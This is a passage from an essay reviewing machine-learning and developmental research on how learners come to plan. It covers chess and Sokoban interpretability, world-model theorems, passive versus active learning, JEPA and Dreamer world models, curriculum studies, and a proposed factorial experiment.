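Checking whether a network has looked ahead is easier in a game, which has fixed rules and a known best move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, which normally combines a neural network with a search program. They removed the search program, so the network had to pick a move in one pass through its layers.

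The researchers used a method called activation patching. They ran the network on a chess puzzle and then on a slightly altered version, for instance with one pawn missing. They then ran it on the original puzzle again, but replaced the numbers that represent one square with those from the altered version. If this made the network less likely to choose the right move, the replaced numbers were important for its choice.

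The researchers patched the square where the player's piece would land on their next turn, after the opponent's reply. Doing this in one of the middle layers reduced the odds of the right move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Patching the unrelated square that mattered most would lower it only to about 37%. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to identify the later move from the network's internal numbers, and it was right 92% of the time.

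The researchers had chosen puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, which left 22,500 out of 900,000. The results therefore show that the network can look ahead in difficult positions, but not that it always does. Even when it looks ahead, it may not use what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solution the network seems to find and then abandon, and argues that the network's learned preferences override its look-ahead.

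The most complete evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error over 250 million steps. Its designers gave it no world model and no method of searching for plans.

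The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict, from the agent's internal numbers for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The agent seemed to extend these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and to replace routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predicted routes became more accurate.

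They then tested whether these routes guided the agent's behaviour. In 200 specially designed puzzles, the agent could take a short route or a longer one, and normally took the short one. The researchers added signals to its final layer that marked the short route as unused and pointed the agent towards the longer one. The agent then solved the puzzle by the longer route 99% of the time, compared with 28% after random changes of similar strength. When they altered the planned route of a box in the same way, the figures were 81% and 4%.

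This agent plans by any reasonable definition, and it learned to plan without a body or human examples. However, its world had only 64 squares and four boxes, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary agent could learn to plan in any environment. The result also shows that practice and look-ahead can be parts of the same explanation, because the agent learned through practice to look ahead.

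### Why success at many goals requires a world model

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) tried to prove mathematically that every successful agent needs a world model, which examining one network at a time cannot show. Their theorem concerns an agent that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals. The agent's chance of reaching a goal must be at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible chance. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as an ideal agent would.

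The proof shows how to infer what an agent knows from its choices. For example, an agent might be given a lever that sometimes opens a door. It has to press the lever ten times, but must first predict whether the door will open more than six times. A competent agent chooses the more likely outcome. An observer can estimate how often the lever works by changing the number six and seeing when the agent's prediction switches. Repeating this for every action in every situation produces a world model.

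Let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads to a particular next situation, and $\hat{P}$ the estimate obtained from the agent's choices. Then

$$\left|\hat{P}-P\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose an outcome happens half the time. An agent that succeeds 90% as often as an ideal one ($\delta=0.1$) and can handle 51 subgoals must encode a probability within about 0.1 of the true one. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an ideal one must be equally accurate if it can handle 501 subgoals. The requirement is weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If something happens 1% of the time, the first agent's estimate could be off by two percentage points, so the agent might put the probability at zero.

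The researchers also proved that one can learn nothing about the world from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results. This supports the view that the need to look beyond the next step makes a world model necessary.

The theorem assumes a finite world whose rules never change, in which the agent sees everything relevant and can get from any situation to any other, so nothing can break permanently. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings, and requires them to handle only goals that combine two different subgoals. In a small simulated world, Richens and colleagues also tested agents that failed completely at some goals, which violates their assumption about competence. They could still recover a fairly accurate world model from these agents, and the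 model improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem cannot settle whether an agent needs a body, because the proof starts from the choices of a finished agent. It applies equally to an agent that learned by moving around, one that learned from text, and one whose designers programmed in the rules. It also does not show that the agent plans. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and situation would contain the same information without predicting anything, and Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not show how an agent uses its model.

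### Taxi routes and an incoherent map

A model can be very good at reaching one kind of goal and still have a poor world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained language-model-style networks on taxi rides in Manhattan (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024). Each ride listed a starting point, a destination and directions such as "north" or "southeast". Some networks learned from the shortest routes, others from approximately shortest routes, and others from random wandering that ended at the destination.

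The network trained on shortest routes found the best route between new pairs of places 97% of the time. But maps reconstructed from the networks' routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. The networks trained on short routes also performed very poorly when the researchers forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with the legal turn to which it had assigned the lowest probability.

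| Training rides | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with a 10% chance of a detour at each turn | Valid routes with a 75% chance | Intersections a later study could reliably identify inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 6% | 0% | 13% |
| Approximately shortest routes | 96% | 4% | 0% | 17% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 100% | 51% | 99.6% |

The last column comes from *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026). Beckmann and colleagues looked inside these networks and agree that the ones trained on short routes represent the city badly. This result does not contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because these networks mastered only one kind of goal and failed when they had to reach the destination by an unusual route.

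The network trained on random rides, however, contains a very accurate map, even though the map Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes was tangled. Beckmann and colleagues confirmed that the network uses its map by changing its internal record of the taxi's position. In 200 test cases, the network's next turn was correct for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted random positions.

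The network makes mistakes because it misidentifies the current intersection. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, so a weak signal for the current one can activate the pattern for another. This happens most when the taxi has driven a long way and is still far from its destination, a situation that was very rare in training but common after repeated detours. Strengthening the signal for the true position raised the success rate under frequent detours from 63% to 72%. The models that steered a robot dog around an office also had trouble tracking the robot's position.

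Beckmann and colleagues show that the network has a good map and represents both its location and the direction of its destination, but not that it compares routes before choosing one. Without the direction signal, which they call a goal compass, the network continued to make legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places. Following such a signal doesn't require comparing routes. A driver can cross much of Manhattan by always taking the street that points most nearly towards the destination, without thinking about the turn after next.

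Comparing the networks suggests that variety in the training data matters more than quality. Someone who only takes the best route learns little about the other streets. But there were also far more random rides, 91 million compared with 31 million and 2.9 million, so some of the advantage may come from quantity. None of the networks chose its own training rides, so the results do not show whether a learner benefits from deciding where to go.

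### Whether practice produces a general agent

Bush and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning, which learned to notice and correct errors in its own reasoning. The practice explanation predicts this. People who follow AI closely disagree about whether more reinforcement learning will produce a general ability to pursue distant goals or only narrower skills.

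Optimists expect a model that has practised in thousands of different simulated workplaces to learn habits that are useful everywhere, such as keeping track of the goal and checking whether a step has worked. Sceptics accept that some skills will transfer but expect each round of training to extend the planning horizon only a little, at a steeply rising cost. They argue that a model that had learned a general method of reasoning should be able to continue for as long as a problem required. Reasoning models seemed to have a limit, which companies raised by training larger successors.

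Others think that the length of a task matters less than how much a worker has to learn about the particular situation. They imagine a company replacing a worker halfway through a project. If a capable stranger could take over after a short conversation, a language model could probably do the job too, however long it lasts. The model would have more trouble if the work depended on months of familiarity with a strange old computer system, since nobody has written that knowledge down. People absorb new information more slowly than models at first, but they can keep building on it for years. One difficulty is that somebody has to decide what the stranger needs to know, which may itself take a deep understanding of the project.

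Time horizons on software tasks have since risen quickly, which is evidence against the prediction that progress would be slow. This rise does not settle the disagreement about transfer, because companies have also trained their models on more software tasks. Models' weaker results on METR's judgement tasks suggest that transfer is limited. The optimists would have stronger evidence if training made a model better at long tasks in an area where it had never practised.

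A related argument is that any system that succeeds at long tasks in an unpredictable world will behave as if it wants something, because it has to keep returning to its goal after obstacles that nobody foresaw. A chess program does this in a limited way when it steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. On this view, a company cannot have an AI system that completes difficult year-long projects without pursuing goals, because completing such projects and pursuing goals are the same ability. The goal may not be the one its trainers intended. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but gave them desires for things like food and sex, and they later invented birth control, which lets them have sex without having children.

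This argument makes a good case that long tasks require agency in the sense used here, but it gives no reason to think this agency must come from having a body, since it applies to anything that keeps overcoming obstacles. It also concerns persistence more than planning, and an agent can persist without looking far ahead, as in the vending-machine test. In an agent with a scaffold, the lasting goal may be a line in a file that the software adds to the model's input before every step. The system as a whole would then pursue the goal, although the model itself would retain nothing between steps.

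### Planning with other people's experience

A language model can predict that someone will slip on wet steps because people have slipped and written about it. Because models inherit human experience this way, defenders of the embodied account can accept that language models plan. They can drop the claim that each agent needs a body and argue instead that some embodied learner must come first. A language model's planning, however good, cannot refute this second claim, because embodied people wrote the model's training text.

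Text can teach a language model the consequences of actions, and it can provide finished plans in which the writer has already worked out which steps matter. Perhaps most usefully, it can teach general methods, such as working backwards from a deadline, which a model can apply to tasks nobody has described. Text conveys less of what people find too obvious to mention or too hard to put into words, such as how far a full cup can tilt before it spills. People also tend to describe the plan that worked and leave out the failed attempts. A model trained on their accounts may therefore know what to do when everything goes well but not how to recover when something goes wrong, which it could learn through practice.

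If every success is attributed to inherited experience, no result could count against the embodied account. To be testable, the explanation has to predict that models get worse as tasks move away from anything people have recorded. The failures with toy blocks fit this prediction, but a lack of robot training would also explain them.

This explanation also weakens the claim that every human planner needs experience of moving. If a machine can plan with knowledge that other people gained by moving, then presumably a child can too. The children with severe SMA who reasoned well had heard other people talk throughout their lives. A defender who says that language models borrow their planning ability from embodied people can hardly deny that these children might do the same. That leaves the much weaker claim that a community needs some members who move.

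### Programs that learned without human examples

Programs that learn by playing against themselves are a better test of whether an embodied learner must develop planning first, because they learn without human examples. DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of chess, shogi and Go but no records of human games. It began with random moves and improved over millions of games against itself. Its neural network learned to suggest promising moves and estimate who was winning, and a search program used both to look ahead. AlphaZero became stronger than the best chess programs of its time, whose evaluation of positions drew on centuries of human play.

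One objection is that the rules gave AlphaZero a perfect world model from the start. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned its own. For each imagined move, its network predicts the reward, the chance of winning and which moves look promising next. MuZero plans by searching through these predictions, without using the rules to work out what an imagined move would do. It matched AlphaZero at all three board games and also learned to play dozens of Atari games.

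People wrote the simulators in which MuZero practised. The simulators carried out its real moves and supplied the list of legal moves and the result of each game. This gave MuZero a world to learn from, but it didn't supply the experience. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page and don't cover when to sacrifice a knight. A child also learns from a world it didn't create, so if supplying a world counted as supplying experience, no learner could have experience of its own.

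Designers make learning easier than the real world does. They choose a small world with a clear score, let the program start again after every mistake, and run millions of games in a few days. Nobody simplifies an infant's world to that extent. Self-play therefore shows that, under favourable conditions, a program can learn to look ahead without inherited experience, but it gives little idea of how well the same method would work in an office or a kitchen.

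Another objection is that people also wrote the search procedure. AlphaZero and MuZero both use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising sequences of moves and devotes more search to those that turn out well. People who already knew how to plan invented this method, so the programs started with a way of planning even though they didn't learn from human games. The Sokoban agent is the best answer to this objection, since nobody gave it a search procedure and it learned something similar by itself.

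AlphaZero and the Sokoban agent are counterexamples to the claim that the knowledge used in planning must come from an embodied learner. A defender of the claim can still point out that embodied people built the computers, but that is true of every machine and has nothing to do with how a machine learns to plan.

The claim could still hold if it were restricted to planning in the ordinary physical and social world. Programs that plan well in games cannot refute that version, and neither can a program that learned about objects by moving a simulated arm, because it would have a body in the sense used here. A counterexample would have to be a program that learned how the physical world works without moving anything in it and without human accounts, perhaps from cameras in places where nobody goes, and then planned well when it was first allowed to act.

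## Training experiments that compare active, passive and staged learning in machines

Two children never have the same brain, family and experiences, so studies of children can't isolate what acting contributes to learning. Engineers can give two neural networks the same design and the same experience in the same order, but let only one act. They can also change the order of the training tasks, leave out the long ones or hide the actions. However, these networks are much simpler than children, and most of the experiments involve plans of a few dozen steps at most.

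### Learning from another network's games

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) made the most exact comparison of acting with watching in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, modelling it on Held and Hein's experiment with kittens. They call it tandem learning, after the bicycle on which only the front rider steers. Two networks learn to play an Atari game. The active network chooses the moves, and both networks learn from recordings of its play. After every million steps, the researchers let each network play alone to measure how much it has learned.

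The passive network usually played much worse than the active one, although it had learned from the same data. The researchers repeated the comparison on 57 games. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different moves in an average of more than 75% of the situations the active network met.

Each network gives every available move a score, which estimates the reward that will follow, and normally plays the move with the highest score. Suppose the active network almost always dodges left when a missile approaches. The recordings then contain few dodges to the right, so both networks have to base their scores for that move on other situations. If the active network's score is too high, it dodges right, loses a life and lowers the score, but little in the recordings corrects the same error in the passive network. When the passive network plays alone, it dodges right and gets into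 situations that the active network rarely met, where its scores are even less reliable.

Ostrovski and colleagues tested this explanation by changing one thing at a time.

| What the researchers changed | What happened to the passive network |
|---|---|
| It used the active network's estimates of future reward as its learning targets | It caught up only a little |
| The active network made more random moves | It did better relative to the active network |
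| It trained more on the same recordings | It got worse |
| It started as an exact copy of the trained active network | Its play still collapsed, except in the easiest games |
| It learned to reproduce the active network's scores | It caught up a lot, and completely in some games |
| 10% to 20% of its training data came from its own play | It caught up substantially |
| Half of its training data came from its own play | It did as well as the active network |

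The most surprising result came from the copied network, which could already play well but got worse when it was trained on recordings of exactly that way of playing. A network of this kind evidently needs to keep making its own mistakes to stay good at a game.

The passive network also improved without acting when it learned the active network's scores, including those for moves the active network did not make. A chess teacher gives a student similar information when she explains why other moves would have lost. Watching may therefore be a poor way to learn mainly when the learner sees the expert's choices without an explanation of the rejected alternatives.

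The experiment changed only who chose the moves, so it is good evidence that interactive experience helps this kind of learner. It isn't evidence that a body helps, and it provides little evidence about planning, because both networks react by rule and never compare sequences of moves. From about 2019, engineers tried to reduce the problem by making passive learners avoid moves that rarely appear in the recordings.

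Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found in 2023 that a passive learner can learn how to experiment. They trained networks to imitate an expert that first tested which variables in a small system affected which others, then used the results to reach a goal. When the networks were later given systems whose variables affected each other in different ways, they ran their own tests and used the results.

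These findings are compatible. Lampinen's networks copied the expert's actions, so they did not have to score actions that nobody had tried. The expert was experimenting on purpose, and the networks could act after training. Their strategies were only a few actions long, but the result means that a learner can acquire the habit of experimenting by copying someone else. The language models that failed at BuilderBench had presumably read about many experiments but rarely tried any, so passive learning does not reliably produce the habit.

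### Planning with a world model learned from recordings

A passive learner can also use recordings to learn what each action does, then work out which action is best once it has a goal. Maes, Le Lidec, LeCun and colleagues (2026) trained a small JEPA this way in *LeWorldModel*. One of its tasks is to push a T-shaped block into a given position on a flat surface. The training data for this task were 20,000 expert attempts, each about 196 steps long, with every image and action included.

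In this JEPA, the encoder's description of an image consists of 192 numbers, and the predictor learns from the recorded actions what the next description will be. Training reduces the difference between the predicted description $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ and the actual one $z_{t+1}$. The network could reduce this difference to zero by giving every image the same description, which would be useless for planning. The researchers therefore added a second term to the quantity that training reduces:

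$$\mathcal{L} = \left\|\hat{z}_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\right\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

The term $\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$ is large when the descriptions $Z$ are bunched together and small when they are spread out and follow a bell curve in every direction. The weight $\lambda$ is usually 0.1.

After training, the system receives a picture of its goal and plans as follows:

1. It encodes the current image and the picture of the goal.
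2. It draws 300 random action sequences, each five steps long. Each step contains five movements, so a sequence covers 25 movements.
3. For each sequence, it runs the predictor five times and measures how far the last predicted description is from the description of the goal.
4. It keeps the 30 sequences that end closest to the goal and draws 300 new ones that resemble them.
5. It repeats this up to 30 times, carries out the resulting sequence, and then looks at the new situation and plans again.

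In the block-pushing task, the search can examine up to 9,000 sequences, which takes 45,000 predictions and less than a second. This is planning in the sense used here, and the system learned everything it needed for it without choosing any actions. It did have an advantage over the riding kitten, because its recordings included the exact action that came before each image. The kitten saw the results of its partner's steps but had no record of the steps.

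Maes and colleagues' system makes short plans, which they name as a limitation. Most of its test goals were situations that a recorded agent had reached 25 timesteps after the starting point. The system had an 18% higher success rate at pushing the block than PLDM, an earlier system that also learned everything from images. But it did worse than PLDM at steering a dot through a doorway. The dot's position could be read equally accurately from both systems' descriptions of the scene, so an accurate description was evidently not enough for good planning.

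The researchers also gave the system a test like those psychologists give to babies. When an object suddenly jumped to another place, the system's prediction error rose sharply. When an object changed colour, the rise was small and not statistically significant. A learner can therefore learn to predict that objects move continuously without having moved any itself, at least in a simple simulated world. This result counts against Piaget's view that a learner has to discover the continuity of motion through its own actions.

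Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) tested a longer horizon in *LeWAM*. Their network also learns which actions usually occur in the recordings, and it proposes similar ones for the world model to evaluate. When the goal was 100 steps away, the system succeeded 46.2% of the time, compared with 10.9% for earlier JEPAs. Most possible 100-step sequences are useless, so knowing what a competent agent tends to do makes the search easier and probably accounts for a large part of the improvement. A passive learner can get that knowledge from recordings, but someone had to act competently to make them.

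### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robot data

Recordings with labelled actions are scarce, but ordinary video is plentiful. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, over 60 times the waking life of the four-year-old in LeCun's example. They hid parts of each clip and trained the network to predict representations of the missing parts. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings that included data on the arms' movements.

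The resulting model could plan the movements of robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. It grasped objects and moved them to new places by searching for actions whose predicted result matched a picture of the goal. For tasks with several stages, people supplied pictures of the intermediate goals, and so did the longest-range part of the planning themselves.

The amounts of data suggest that a planner needs far fewer hours of action than of passive video. They don't show how much the video contributed to the planning, which would require comparing this robot with one trained on the 62 hours of action data alone. Assran and colleagues found that a network trained on 22 million videos classified images and clips about one percentage point more accurately than one trained on 2 million, but classification accuracy is weak evidence about robot planning.

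Even the ordinary videos reflected human choices, because people decided where to point the cameras and the training set included 134,000 hours of tutorials in which people demonstrate tasks. If a crawling baby remembers a hiding place because she looks where she is going, a network trained on such videos benefits from similar choices that other people made, and learns from their experience through images instead of text.

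### Practising inside a learned simulator

The longest task a machine has learned from recordings in these experiments is finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft. A player has to collect wood, make tools from it, use them to get stone and iron for better tools, and dig deep underground. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent called Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The agent never played the actual game during training.

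Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the next images from the recorded images and actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to recognise when they had completed a smaller task, such as making a pickaxe. Finally, it practised inside its own world model, which generated the images that would follow from the actions it chose. Reinforcement learning favoured the actions that led to predicted success.

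This imagined practice addresses the weakness of the passive Atari networks. If Dreamer 4 overestimates a move, it will try the move in its simulator and get a bad result, provided the world model predicts that result correctly. It therefore gets a form of interactive experience from data it did not collect.

Hafner and colleagues tested agents in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new world. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of them and found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven games. An agent that started from Gemma 3, a model trained on text and images, and learned to imitate the players made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Imagined practice made Dreamer 4 more successful and faster, and it helped most with the hardest items. This before-and-after comparison is the fairest, since the network and the recordings were the same.

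Although the task takes more than 20,000 actions, Dreamer 4 did not plan that far ahead. Its training reduced the value of a reward by 0.3% for every action it lay in the future. The number of actions after which a reward counts only half as much is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.997} \approx 231,$$

which is less than 12 seconds of play. A diamond 24,000 actions away would have had a value of practically zero. The researchers therefore defined 20 smaller tasks and, during the test, told the agent which one to pursue next, in a fixed order. People again supplied the subgoals.

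The trained agent also didn't predict the results of its actions before acting. It used the world model for practice and then followed a learned policy, so it planned only in Machado's looser sense.

In another experiment, the researchers hid most of the action labels to test how much of what Dreamer 4 learned came from watching. They measured how accurately each model predicted video when given the next actions. Scores run from 0% for a model trained without action labels to 100% for one trained with all of them. The two columns use different measures of image quality.

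| Hours with action labels, out of 2,541 | Pixel accuracy | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 85% | 100% |

A model given action labels from only one of the game's three dimensions also made fairly good predictions in the other two, which look very different. A learner can evidently get most of its knowledge of a world from watching and needs only a little action data to connect that knowledge to its controls. However, this experiment tested only the predictions, and the agent that found diamonds had learned from all the action labels.

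*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every agent trained with an earlier version of Dreamer found at least one diamond within 100 million steps of its own play, without human recordings. Such recordings are therefore not necessary for this task. The result doesn't show whether acting is better or worse than watching, because the earlier agents had simpler controls, with ready-made commands for crafting tools. They had a simulated body and learned by acting, although people had decided which steps on the way to a diamond would earn a reward.

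### Easy lessons before hard ones

Developmental learning also depends on the order in which things are learned. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) tests whether networks benefit from a concept infants acquire early, the difference between living and nonliving things.

The networks took a sequence of simple pictures of two objects and an actor as input and predicted whether the actor would go left or right. A living actor, such as a girl, returned to the object she had approached before, even when it had changed sides. A lifeless actor, such as a suitcase, moved to the same side as before. The "cognitive" network received a label indicating whether the actor was living, while the "naive" network had to infer this from the actor's behaviour.

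| Test | With the label | Without the label |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar actors, 320 training examples | 100% | About 80% |
| Familiar actors, 1,280 training examples | 100% | 87% |
| New actors, in longer sequences | 100% | 65% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so without the label the second network hardly learned to deal with new actors. But this is weaker evidence for staged learning than it looks, because the networks differed in the information they were given as well as the order in which they learned it, and the label solved half of the problem. An experiment on order alone would give both networks the same labels and examples but teach only one the concept first. The task also required only a single prediction about someone else's next move, not a plan.

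Experiments that change only the order of the training examples have conflicting results. In 1993 the psychologist Jeffrey Elman trained a network on sentences such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". The network failed when trained on complex sentences from the start but succeeded when it began with simple ones, or with a short memory that gradually grew. Elman suggested that children might benefit from their limited memories in the same way. Six years later, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut found that similar networks learned the complex sentences well from the start, and that beginning with simple ones made the networks perform worse.

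In 2021, Xiaoxia Wu and colleagues compared many ways of ordering training images for image recognition. Showing easy images first made little difference unless training time was short or many labels were wrong. If this applies more widely, a good order saves training time, which would fit the claim that staged learning is useful in practice but not the claim that it is necessary.

What these networks had learned did not affect the data they received, whereas a baby must learn to crawl before it can reach the next room. Sébastien Forestier, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues built a robot with a similar constraint. Its arm could move a joystick that controlled a toy robot, which could push a ball. The robot chose its own goals and favoured those at which it was improving. It could not practise moving the ball until it had learned to control the toy robot, so its skills had to develop in stages.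 This is one of the closest machine versions of developmental learning, but each attempt consisted of one arm movement, so the robot learned a chain of causes without having to plan a long series of actions.

### Long tasks in an invented world of recipes

Researchers rarely know what a language model was trained on, so they cannot tell whether it learned to plan from short examples, long ones or practice. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training a model from scratch on an invented corpus of 1.2 billion tokens. The corpus covers three domains (alchemy, livestock farming and electronics), in which the model has to follow recipes to combine materials into a target item. Short tasks take one to five steps, medium ones six to eight, and long ones nine or more. The model had up to 20 steps to finish each task.

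One version of the model learned to name the next materials directly. The other first learned to write out its reasoning, working backwards from the goal. To make a star elixir, for example, it writes that it needs a ruby matrix, that the ruby matrix needs nymph gel, and that it already has the two ingredients for nymph gel, which it then combines. This version succeeded on 98.9% of short tasks, compared with 89.5% for the version that acted directly. Its advantage grew to 39 percentage points on medium-length tasks and 46 on long ones.

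Men and colleagues attribute this advantage to an internal world model. But the written reasoning also taught the model the recipes and subgoals in words, and gave it more computation before each action. Any of these could explain the advantage. In the terms used for children, the model that reasoned received more guidance through language, although neither model had acted yet.

The researchers then varied how many long examples the model saw while keeping the number of training steps the same. The table gives the share of tasks that the model completed in at least one of eight attempts.

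| Training tasks | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short only | 93% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Short, and 5% of the middle ones | 94% | 52% | 1.3% |
| Short and middle, and 5% of the long ones | 91% | 47% | 11% |
| Short and middle, and half of the long ones | 99% | 90% | 79% |

A model that could reliably perform each step on its own could not combine eight steps until it was trained on some longer examples. This counts against the idea that long-range planning emerges by itself from well-practised simple skills. The experiment does not directly test staged learning, because the researchers changed the mixture of tasks but not their order.

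The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. A model trained on all the short and middle tasks succeeded in 88% of its attempts at the middle tasks, but adding 5% of the long tasks to the training reduced this to 42%. More varied training should not have lowered the success rate that much.

### When mistakes teach and when they mislead

In another experiment, Men and colleagues added examples in which someone picks materials without reasoning and often picks the wrong ones. With only good examples, the model succeeded in 79% of attempts, averaged over the three task lengths. Its success rate fell to 26% when half the kinds of example were bad, and to 15% when two thirds were. In the worst case, the model never completed a long task.

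The passive Atari networks, by contrast, did relatively better when the active network made more random moves, and the network trained on random taxi rides learned the best map of Manhattan. The results differ because a network that learns the consequences of actions benefits from seeing bad ones fail, while the recipe model learned to imitate actions, including the bad ones. People's written records may therefore be more useful to a model if they state what went wrong.

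Next, the researchers let the models practise. In one method, the model received a reward only if it finished the task. In the other, a more capable teacher model assessed every word of each attempt. These are the results for the model with the worst training data, again averaged over short, middle and long tasks.

| Length of the practice tasks | Reward at the end | Feedback from a teacher |
|---|---|---|
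| No practice | 15% | 15% |
| Short | 23% | 34% |
| Middle | 15% | 34% |
| Long | 14% | 34% |

When the model practised long tasks for a reward at the end, it learned nothing useful. It almost never succeeded, and the reward did not identify which of its many steps had been good. The teacher solved much of this problem, which is called credit assignment. Both methods used the model's own attempts, so they gave it the same kind of interactive experience. The result therefore supports the social account, in which other people help a learner see which of her actions mattered. But even with the teacher, the model completed only about 5% of long tasks.

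In these experiments, practice was better at selecting habits than at teaching facts. It made almost no difference to the model trained only on good examples. It helped most when the model had been trained on both good and bad ways of working and had to learn which to prefer. When the teacher's recipes differed from the student's, the teacher's feedback damaged what the student had already learned without fully replacing it.

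The models practised only alchemy but also improved at farming and electronics. After practising long tasks with a teacher, the weakest model succeeded at 63% of short farming tasks, up from 41%. Optimists about reinforcement learning predict this sort of transfer. However, the three domains have the same structure and the model already knew the farming recipes, so it only had to apply a habit it had already practised.

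### Household experience written down for a language model

In 2023 Jiannan Xiang, Zhiting Hu and colleagues used VirtualHome, a simulator in which a character moves around a house and handles objects, to test whether language models benefit from bodily experience. They recorded the character carrying out household tasks and exploring at random. They then turned the recordings into text, such as plans for a chore or questions about where an object had ended up, and trained existing language models on it.

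The models became better at tracking objects and planning chores, including some chores that were not in the training data. The researchers also tried to preserve what the models had learned from ordinary text. But a search program had chosen many of the character's actions, and the language models never controlled the character. They learned from a written account of another agent's experience, much as they had learned from human writing. The improvement suggests that ordinary text leaves out useful facts about moving things around a house, but not that a model has to discover those facts by moving things itself.

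The household plans were also short, and many of the tests involved the same kind of simulated house as the training. The experiments did not test whether the models also got better at scheduling a project or repairing a program, as they should if bodily experience taught them to plan in general.

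## Experiments that could separate the explanations

Most of the evidence so far fits more than one explanation of how learners come to plan, so the table below compares what each explanation predicts for four experiments. On the interactive account, which is a weaker version of the embodied one, a learner has to act and receive the consequences but does not need a body.

| Explanation | Machines with and without a body | Children who practise choosing or climbing routes | Early powered cars for children with spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) | Children with SMA treated early or late |
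|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied | A body helps with long tasks if the network controls it | Children who climb get better at tower puzzles, even if someone else chose the route | Children with cars plan better | Early-treated children plan better, and cars help the others catch up |
| Interactive | Control over actions helps, but a body adds little | Children who choose routes get better, whether or not they climb | Cars help no more than a game the child controls by gaze | Any good way to act helps late-treated children catch up |
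| Social and linguistic | Text about plans and goals helps most | Children who hear an adult explain how to choose get better | No difference if adults talk equally with all the children | No difference if the children can take part equally in conversation |
| Maturation or evolved priors | The network's design matters more than any of these | No group improves much more than another | No difference | Early-treated children plan better only if treatment protects the brain, and cars don't help |
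| **Status** | New proposal | Published wall, new training experiment | Trial partly reported, new planning task | Published drug studies, new comparison |

### A machine experiment with four switches

*Toward a Causal Science of Early Play?* (Serino and Ossmy, 2025) suggests simulating young children with artificial agents. Researchers would change an agent's motor abilities, the objects around it or the social feedback it gets, then test whether the changes that helped the agent also help children. The paper focuses mainly on attention, memory and executive function, and the experiment proposed here applies a similar idea to planning.

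Neural networks with the same architecture learn about the same simulated village, where they can cook, build and trade. Researchers switch four things on or off.

| Switch | On | Off |
|---|---|---|
| Body | The network moves a simulated body and sees through a camera on its head | It types commands such as "put the pot on the fire" and sees the village through fixed cameras |
| Control | It chooses its own actions | It receives a record of everything an active partner sensed and did |
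| Order | Easy tasks come first and prepare it for harder ones | The same tasks come in random order |
| Text | It reads accounts of village life that include people's plans and goals | It reads equally long accounts of the same events without the plans and goals |

The experiment varies the body, the task order, the text, and whether the network is active or yoked. Each factor has two settings, which gives 16 versions. Researchers train eight networks of each version from different random starting points, using the same amount of computation for each of the 128. Each of the 64 active networks has a yoked copy with the same body, task order and text.

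This is called a factorial design, and its advantage is that every network contributes to every comparison. To find the effect of a body, researchers compare the 64 networks that have one with the 64 that don't. They can use the same 128 networks to test whether control, order or text matters.

All the networks should learn a world model and use it to compare sequences of actions. If they only learned scores for actions, the yoked copies would probably fail for the same reason the passive Atari networks did, and we would learn little about planning.

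### What the networks have to do

After training, every network gets new tasks whose shortest solutions take 10, 100 or 1,000 steps. Each network does the tasks twice, once with the body and once with typed commands, after a short practice period with both. Otherwise, each network would have an advantage when the test used the controls it had trained with.

Mistakes add up over a long task, so success depends on more than planning. Researchers therefore need a test in which one early choice matters much later. For example, the network might have to choose one of two tools before crossing a river that it can't cross again, when only one tool will open a gate on the other side. Researchers would score only the choice, so later slips wouldn't count, and they could put the gate 10, 100 or 1,000 steps away. The right tool has to depend on rules that change from task to task, or the network could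 pass by habit.

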